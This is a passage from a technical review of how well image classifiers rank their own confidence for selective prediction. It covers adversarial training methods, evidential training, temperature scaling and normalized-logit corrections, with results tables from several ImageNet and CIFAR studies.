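$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \Big]$$

$D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and $\beta$ sets how much that difference matters. AT-AWP and TRADES-AWP add adversarial weight perturbation, which also alters the network's weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss. IKL-AT uses a modified measure of the difference between outputs, and TRADES-EMFF also combines evidence from several of the network's internal features.

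Sournac and colleagues tested the networks on clean images, naturally corrupted images and adversarial images generated with AutoAttack. Their main measure was AUGRC, which evaluates selective prediction, and their main results do not include calibration errors such as ECE.

They found that higher accuracy under attack often came with worse ranking. Averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images and all four kinds of augmentation, IKL-AT had higher accuracy than AT (69.90% against 68.05%) but a worse AUGRC (8.00% against 7.85%). AT-AWP had practically the same accuracy as AT but a worse AUGRC of 8.02%. TRADES-AWP was an exception, improving on AT in both accuracy (70.29%) and AUGRC (7.68%).

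Because AUGRC combines accuracy with ranking, these averages don't show how much the ranking itself changed. The AUROCs in the next table are calculated from the published accuracy and AUGRC using Traub and colleagues' formula. They are for WRN-34-10, the larger of the two networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with the simplest augmentation. They are approximate because the published figures are averages over three runs. EV-AT is the method Sournac and colleagues propose.

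| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean AUGRC (%) | Clean AUROC | Attacked accuracy (%) | Attacked AUGRC (%) | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.1 | 2.79 | 0.87 | 51.6 | 12.32 | 0.98 |
| AT-AWP | 85.3 | 2.96 | 0.85 | 53.6 | 11.64 | 0.97 |
| TRADES | 84.5 | 3.83 | 0.80 | 52.9 | 12.82 | 0.93 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9 | 3.58 | 0.81 | 55.9 | 11.26 | 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0 | 3.48 | 0.81 | 56.2 | 11.27 | 0.93 |
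| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0 | 3.67 | 0.80 | 50.4 | 14.03 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2 | 2.20 | 0.86 | 55.4 | 10.70 | 0.97 |

The six existing methods have almost the same clean accuracy, but the two AT methods have clean AUROCs of 0.85 or more, while the four that pull clean and attacked outputs together score about 0.80. The AT methods also rank clean images better with the Cutout and AugMix augmentations. This fits the idea that forcing outputs to agree across a neighbourhood shrinks the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, though the benchmark doesn't test this directly.

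The calculation also supports one of Sournac and colleagues' claims about ranking, although they illustrate it poorly. They describe IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP as weak in AUGRC on attacked images with this augmentation, but their table gives these two the lowest, and therefore best, AUGRCs of the six existing methods. The AUROCs are better evidence for the claim. Both methods are more than four points more accurate under attack than AT, but their AUROCs are 0.93 and 0.94, compared with 0.98 for AT.

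For networks with AUROCs above 0.90, Sournac and colleagues go too far when they write that uncertainty no longer separates correct from incorrect predictions under attack. But some errors still have very high confidence, which is a problem in practice. With AugMix augmentation, keeping errors to at most 5% of answers meant that TRADES-AWP could answer for only 26% of the attacked images, IKL-AT for 23% and TRADES-EMFF for 18%.

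The benchmark's main results compare adversarial methods only with one another, not with ordinary training. Galil and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10, well above the 0.80 to 0.87 in the table for clean images. The size of this gap is uncertain because the two studies used different networks, but Grabinski and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with their six networks.

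### Training the evidence

EV-AT, short for evidential adversarial training, tries to protect the ranking by changing what the network outputs. For each class $k$ the network gives an amount of evidence $e_k$, which can't be negative. Adding 1 gives $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, and the class probability is $\alpha_k / S$, where $S$ is the sum of all the $\alpha$ values. (The $\alpha$ values define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities.)

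With ten classes and no evidence, every class gets a probability of 0.1. With 90 units of evidence for "cat" and none for anything else, "cat" gets 91/100, or 0.91. With 5 units, it gets 6/15, or 0.40. The network abstains when the entropy of these probabilities is high, which happens when there is little evidence or the evidence conflicts.

The loss on clean images has two parts. The first simplifies to $-\log(\alpha_y/S)$, which is the ordinary cross-entropy with $\log \alpha_k$ as the logits. The second penalizes evidence for any class other than the true one.

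A further term, with weight $\beta$, keeps the values of $\log \alpha_k$ similar on clean and attacked versions of an image. Sournac and colleagues prove that if an attack changes each of these values by at most $\rho$, it changes each class probability by at most a factor of $e^{2\rho}$, or about 22% for $\rho = 0.1$. Since the decision to abstain depends only on the probabilities, this also limits how much an attack can affect that decision.

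EV-AT reached an average accuracy of 71.84% and an average AUGRC of 6.52 across the four kinds of augmentation and both clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, better than every existing method on both measures. But its advantage over plain AT comes mainly from accuracy. In the table above, AT has a slightly higher AUROC on both clean and attacked images. Calculated the same way for clean images, AUROC is also higher for AT with Cutout (0.86 against 0.83), but higher for EV-AT with AutoAugment (0.85 against 0.83). EV-AT ranks predictions better than the TRADES methods and IKL-AT do, so it mostly restores the ranking quality that those methods lose.

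Sournac and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of EV-AT one at a time, using AugMix augmentation. Replacing the evidential loss on clean images with ordinary cross-entropy worsened AUGRC from 6.67 to 7.88, so the evidential loss contributes. An attack aimed at the ordinary cross-entropy gave a slightly better AUGRC (6.38) than one aimed at the evidence, so the evidence-based attack isn't needed. EV-AT also includes adversarial weight perturbation, and without it AUGRC rose to 8.21, worse than the 7.93 of plain AT with the same augmentation.

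## Re-scoring the same classifiers after adjusting their confidence

EV-AT is designed to improve a network's ranking during training. Adjusting the confidence of a finished network takes much less compute, because it needs some labelled images but no retraining. If this adjustment removes the difference between two training regimes, the networks probably had similar information about which images are hard and differed mainly in how their logits mapped to confidence. A difference that remains after the adjustment is stronger evidence in favour of one regime.

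### Temperature scaling in the survey of 523 classifiers

Galil and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every classifier in their survey. They fitted each network's temperature on 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and tested the scaled network on the other 45,000. Scaling usually improved both ECE and AUROC. The better ECE was expected, but they knew of no earlier report that scaling also helps selective prediction.

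Temperature scaling harmed some networks. It can even make ECE worse, because the temperature is chosen to minimize cross-entropy, and lowering cross-entropy does not always lower ECE. AUROC mostly improved for networks with a fitted temperature below 1, which raises confidence, and tended to get worse for those with a temperature above 1. Changes in ECE did not follow this pattern.

The order of the architecture families stayed similar, and the successful vision transformers remained among the best. But the weak families closed most of their gap with the mediocre ones, and the fastest versions of HardCoRe-NAS, a family found by an automated search for efficient designs, rose to the top in calibration.

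### How one temperature reorders images

Temperature scaling can reorder images, as an earlier example showed, because it affects close and distant rival classes differently. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the confidence as

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} r_j^{1/T}}, \qquad r_j = e^{z_j - z_{\text{top}}}$$

where the sum runs over every class except the predicted one. The ratio $r_j$ is close to 1 for a near rival and close to 0 for a distant one. A temperature of 0.5 squares every ratio.

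| Logits | Sum of ratios at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=1$ | Sum at $T=0.5$ | Confidence at $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.271 | 0.787 | 0.037 | 0.965 |
| (1.4, 0, −10) | 0.247 | 0.802 | 0.061 | 0.943 |

At the normal temperature, the first image's two competing classes have a higher combined probability, relative to the top class, than the second image's one close competitor. The classifier is therefore less confident about the first image. Halving the temperature squares each class's probability ratio to the top class, which shrinks the smaller ratios more, so the first image then has the higher confidence. As the temperature approaches zero, the ranking depends only on the gap between the two largest logits, which is 2 for the first image and 1.4 for the second.

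Rabanser and Papernot argue that temperature scaling can only ever reorder a tiny share of images, because two images have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That doesn't follow, because the fitted temperature can reverse two images' order without being the exact temperature at which their confidences are equal. The two images in the table have equal confidence at $T = 0.87$, and any lower temperature reverses their original order.

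With 1,000 classes, there is much more room for reordering. In an example from Cattelan and Silva, the convolutional network EfficientNet-B3 gives the classes it ranks 100th or lower twice as much total weight as the runner-up. After they fitted a temperature for selective prediction, those classes together had 0.5% as much weight as the runner-up.

### Eighty-four classifiers and a different score

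Cattelan and Silva tested how much such corrections can help on 84 ImageNet classifiers from torchvision and timm, including several that had stood out in Galil's survey. They used 5,000 images for fitting and 45,000 for testing, and repeated this with ten random splits. Unlike Galil and colleagues, they mostly chose the settings that gave the lowest AURC instead of the lowest cross-entropy.

To compare networks of different accuracy, they introduced the normalized AURC:

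$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{e - \text{AURC}^*}$$

Here $e$ is the error rate and $\text{AURC}^*$ is the lowest AURC possible at that error rate. A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1, whatever the network's accuracy. Under excess AURC, the score of a random ranking depends on accuracy. Of the two imaginary share-price models, model A scores 1 and model B scores 0. Like AURC, the measure gives heavy weight to confident errors.

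The most successful correction dispenses with the softmax. It subtracts the mean logit $\mu$ from every logit, divides by a measure of their overall size called the $p$-norm, and uses the largest result as the confidence:

$$g = \frac{z_{\text{top}} - \mu}{\big(\sum_k |z_k - \mu|^p\big)^{1/p}}$$

The only setting to choose is $p$, and trying the whole numbers from 0 to 10 is enough. The result lies between 0 and 1, but it does not estimate the chance that the prediction is right.

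If the logits already average zero, the score equals $(1 + \sum_j |z_j/z_{\text{top}}|^p)^{-1/p}$, where $j$ runs over the other classes. This resembles the softmax formula, but each class's contribution now depends on the size of its logit relative to the top logit. Suppose the top logit is 8, one rival class has a logit of 4, and the other 998 classes are split about equally between 0.8 and −0.8. The next table shows how much the rival and the other 998 classes add to the sum.

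| Score | Serious rival | Other 998 classes together |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $T = 1$ | 0.018 | 0.44 |
| Softmax, $T = 0.5$ | 0.00034 | 0.00029 |
| Normalized logit, $p = 5$ | 0.031 | 0.010 |

In the ordinary softmax, the unlikely classes together outweigh the one plausible alternative 24 to 1, so the confidence depends little on whether a second class is plausible. With either correction, the plausible alternative outweighs all the unlikely classes combined.

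The benefit varies greatly between networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the worst AUROC in Galil's survey, while VGG16 is an older and less accurate convolutional network.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL: NAURC | AUROC | VGG16: NAURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.440 | 0.773 | 0.184 | 0.866 |
| Temperature fitted to cross-entropy | 0.351 | 0.811 | 0.185 | 0.865 |
| Temperature fitted to AURC | 0.196 | 0.861 | 0.184 | 0.866 |
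| Normalized largest logit | 0.169 | 0.874 | 0.202 | 0.855 |

A single temperature raised the AUROC of EfficientNet-V2-XL by almost nine points, so the effect of reordering images by confidence is not always small. The normalized logit raised the network's AUROC from the bottom of the survey to above 0.85, the survey's median before correction. Before the correction, no confidence threshold could bring the network's error rate down to 2%. Afterwards, it could reach 2% while classifying 55% of the images, compared with 62% for ViT-L/16-384, which had the survey's highest AUROC.

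None of the corrections improved VGG16, and the normalized logit made it worse. Cattelan and Silva therefore keep the ordinary softmax when they see no gain on the fitting images. Under this rule, 58 of the 84 networks improved noticeably.

The improvement also depends on how the temperature is chosen. Averaged over all 84 networks, with negligible gains and losses counted as zero, NAURC improved by 0.037 with a temperature fitted to cross-entropy, by 0.058 with one fitted to AURC, and by 0.069 with the normalized logit. Galil and colleagues fitted the temperature to cross-entropy, so their results understate how much of the poor ranking can be fixed.

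### Accuracy after the correction

After the correction, a network's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it performed at selective prediction, and the rank correlation between accuracy and AURC was extremely close to 1. No seemingly excellent classifier still had useless confidence estimates, as EfficientNet-V2-XL had before the correction.

This correlation is less informative about small differences between training regimes. AURC depends on the error rate, and the networks' accuracy ranged from 57% to 89%, so accuracy would largely determine AURC even if some ranking differences remained, as they did. For example, RegNetX-1.6GF, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16-SAM, a transformer trained with Xiangning Chen's recipe, are both about 80% accurate. Their NAURCs were 0.328 and 0.157 before the correction. The correction lowered the convolutional network's NAURC to 0.174, and the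 transformer needed no correction, so about a tenth of the gap remained.

The list of networks also lets us compare two training recipes for one architecture, ViT-B/32, neither of which uses a teacher. In Galil's survey, Torchvision's recipe was in the weaker group and Chen's was in the excellent one. The AURC for Chen's version can be calculated from its accuracy and NAURC.

| Recipe for ViT-B/32 | Accuracy (%) | NAURC before | NAURC after | AURC before | AURC after |
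|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torchvision | 76.0 | 0.228 | 0.172 | 0.079 | 0.067 |
| Chen and colleagues | 73.7 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.076 | 0.076 |

With the ordinary softmax, Chen's network is the better selective classifier despite its lower accuracy. After the correction, the two networks rank their predictions about equally well, and torchvision's is better because it makes fewer mistakes. If some labelled images are available for the correction, someone relying on the uncorrected results would therefore choose the wrong training recipe.

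### Underconfidence and poor ranking

Cattelan and Silva found that networks that gave many predictions a confidence above 0.999 usually ranked them well and gained little from correction, whereas less confident networks tended to rank poorly and gain a lot. They had instead expected overconfidence to cause poor ranking. They reasoned that a network might have overfitted where its logits are unusually large, so normalizing the logits would penalize likely mistakes.

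This agrees with Galil's finding that temperatures below 1 tend to help the ranking.

Fixing the ranking can leave the networks poorly calibrated. Across the 84 networks, ECE was 0.131 with the ordinary softmax and 0.030 with a temperature fitted to cross-entropy. When the researchers fitted the temperature to AURC instead, ECE was still 0.104, because the correction that helped the ranking often made the networks overconfident. A user who needs both properties could first fix the ranking and then fit a rising curve that converts the scores into probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot point out that this conversion keeps the order of the images. Merging many scores into a few bins, however, would create ties and destroy part of the ranking.

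Cattelan and Silva suspected that label smoothing and mixup caused the underconfidence. Xia and colleagues tested the suspicion about label smoothing with networks that differed only in their smoothing. Smoothing harmed selective prediction on ImageNet, and normalizing the logits, which takes little compute, effectively cancelled that harm. Smoothing suppresses the top logit unevenly, and normalization compensates by lowering confidence as that logit grows.

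### What a correction could do to distillation's lead

If adjusting confidence can mostly fix poor ranking, it may also give undistilled networks part of distillation's advantage. The 84-classifier study doesn't test this, because it did not compare distilled networks with matched undistilled ones. Galil and colleagues scaled the confidences of all 523 networks, but the gains they report for distillation come from the unscaled confidences.

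The plots include temperature scaling beside the training methods, and distillation had the highest median gain in AUROC. This doesn't show that distillation provides a benefit that adjusting confidence after training cannot, because the median for temperature scaling includes many networks that needed no correction, and fitting the temperature to cross-entropy achieves only part of the possible improvement.

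For pairs that follow the DeiT recipe, correcting both networks' confidence could help separate the possible explanations for the student's advantage. If the student does better mainly because it trains less on smoothed and mixed labels, the correction should improve the undistilled network more and close most of the gap. The damage from smoothing, at least, is known to be repairable. If the teacher instead gives the student better information about which images are hard, the student's logits should differ in ways that one fitted number can't reproduce, and its lead should persist.

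Such a test needs no training. It would fit a separate correction for each network in a pair, using the same labelled images, and compare AUROC before and after. It would also work for the two-headed DeiT students, whose final output is an average of probabilities rather than a set of logits. Cattelan and Silva's method can use the logarithms of those probabilities, because log softmax probabilities differ from logits only by a constant, which the method removes when it subtracts the mean.

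A more accurate student would keep its accuracy advantage regardless of the ranking, because neither correction changes the predicted class. Hebbalaguppe's experiments suggest that temperature scaling can provide most of the calibration benefit of a well-calibrated teacher.

Adjusting confidence could also change the results for larger-data pretraining. Galil's pretraining pairs included networks from the EfficientNet-V2 family, which has a severe but repairable ranking problem. EfficientNet-V2-XL was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while the slightly smaller EfficientNet-V2-L in the 84-classifier study learned from ImageNet-1k alone. Both are about 86% accurate. Their NAURCs were 0.440 and 0.248 before correction, but 0.169 and 0.161 afterwards. The two networks differ in size, so they are not a matched pair, but most of the apparent harm from pretraining here has little to do with how well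 they can recognize hard images.

The effect of these corrections on adversarially trained networks is harder to predict. These networks tend to be underconfident on clean images, and corrections usually fix underconfidence. But the networks in Cattelan and Silva's study were underconfident after ordinary training, and rescaling an adversarially trained network's logits can't restore the evidence from easily altered image features that it learned to ignore.

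### What limits a classifier after calibration

Rabanser and Papernot studied the errors that remain after calibration. They define the selective classification gap as the difference between a network's accuracy at a given coverage and the accuracy it would have if it answered all its correct predictions first. The area under this gap across all coverages is the excess AURC. They attribute the gap to five sources:

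- labels that are unpredictable even for an ideal classifier;
- a network too limited to learn the best decision rule;
- a confidence score that orders the predictions badly;
- the limited number of test images;
- imperfect training and differences between training and test data.

They also bound the gap above by the sum of these terms, but the bound is false as printed. Suppose every image has a 0.2 chance of belonging to class 1, and a classifier always predicts class 1. At a coverage of 0.2, the ideal accuracy is 1 and the actual accuracy is 0.2, so the gap is 0.8. By the paper's definitions, unpredictable labels contribute 0.2, and the network's limits and poor ordering contribute nothing. The error is in the definition of the network's limits. The best achievable accuracy here is 0.8, so defining the limits as the shortfall from that accuracy would add the missing 0.6.

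The experiments don't depend on this formula. On CIFAR-100, the researchers trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50, each with five random starts. Temperature scaling improved ECE in all three but left the selective classification gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which revises doubtful labels during training, narrowed the gap slightly. Combining five separately trained networks narrowed it most, though excess AURC also improves with higher accuracy, which such ensembles usually have.

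This result seems to conflict with the large improvements on ImageNet because the networks differ. Rabanser and Papernot trained theirs with ordinary cross-entropy and simple crops and flips, without smoothed or mixed labels. Their networks are therefore more like VGG16, which temperature scaling also didn't improve, than like EfficientNet-V2-XL. A correction that takes little compute can undo the damage that some modern training recipes do to the confidence score, but it adds no information about the images.

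Their advice to practitioners lists distillation as a remedy for a network's limited capacity, because a student can inherit accuracy from a larger teacher. For poor ranking, they recommend other methods, such as ensembles or an additional output that learns to predict the network's own mistakes. On this view, distillation improves the ranking mainly because it makes the predictions more accurate. They ran no experiments with distillation, so this explanation is untested in their work.

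### The need for labelled images

A correction needs labelled images that the network has not trained on, whereas a distilled network can be used as it is. Cattelan and Silva found that fewer than 500 images, or one for every two classes, were enough to choose a nearly optimal $p$ on ImageNet, and fewer than 100 were enough on CIFAR-100. Fitting a temperature took more data. When they cut the fitting set from 5,000 images to 500, the average gain from a temperature fitted to AURC fell from 0.058 to 0.052, while the gain from the normalized logit fell only from 0.069 to 0.067.

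Most of the networks could have shared one setting. With $p$ fixed at 5 for every network, the average gain was 0.068. Labels are still needed to decide whether to apply the correction, because this average does not count losses and a network like VGG16 would get worse. A network's typical confidence, which can be measured without labels, might be enough to decide this, but the researchers did not test such a rule.

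Correcting a classifier's confidence takes labelled images, but selective prediction usually needs them anyway. An engineer who wants at most 1% errors needs labelled images to find the right threshold, because a network's raw confidence is rarely accurate enough to set it. By Rabanser and Papernot's formula, a threshold set for 50% coverage using 500 images gives an actual coverage that is off by about two percentage points. The same images can be used for the correction, so it requires little extra labelling. The extra labelling is a greater burden in fields such as medicine, where each label may take an expert's time and some classes are rare.

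### When the test images change

A correction fitted on one kind of image could fail on another, so Cattelan and Silva fitted their corrections on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on two other sets. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. ImageNet-C contains the original validation images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity.

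NAURC improved by similar amounts on ImageNetV2 and on the original images. The researchers also measured how many of the changed images a ResNet-50 with 80.8% accuracy on ordinary photographs could classify while keeping that accuracy.

| Test images | Accuracy on all images (%) | Coverage with softmax (%) | Coverage with fitted temperature (%) | Coverage with normalized logit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
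| ImageNetV2 | 69.8 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 2 | 58.9 | 52.3 | 55.9 | 58.6 |

The normalized logit helped on both sets of images, but the gains were small compared with the coverage lost when the images changed. The temperature helped only on the damaged images.

The two groups describe the effect of such changes differently. Cattelan and Silva found that ranking got worse on the new images, but no more than they expected from the drop in accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot tested damaged CIFAR-10 images and tissue scans from a hospital that had supplied no training data. They found that the selective classification gap widened and concluded that abstaining no longer isolated the easy images.

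Part of that widening arises because excess AURC depends on accuracy. It equals NAURC multiplied by $-a \ln a$, where $a$ is the accuracy. This factor is 0.17 for the ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and 0.35 at severity 3, where its accuracy is 50%. The excess AURC would therefore double even if the network's NAURC stayed the same.
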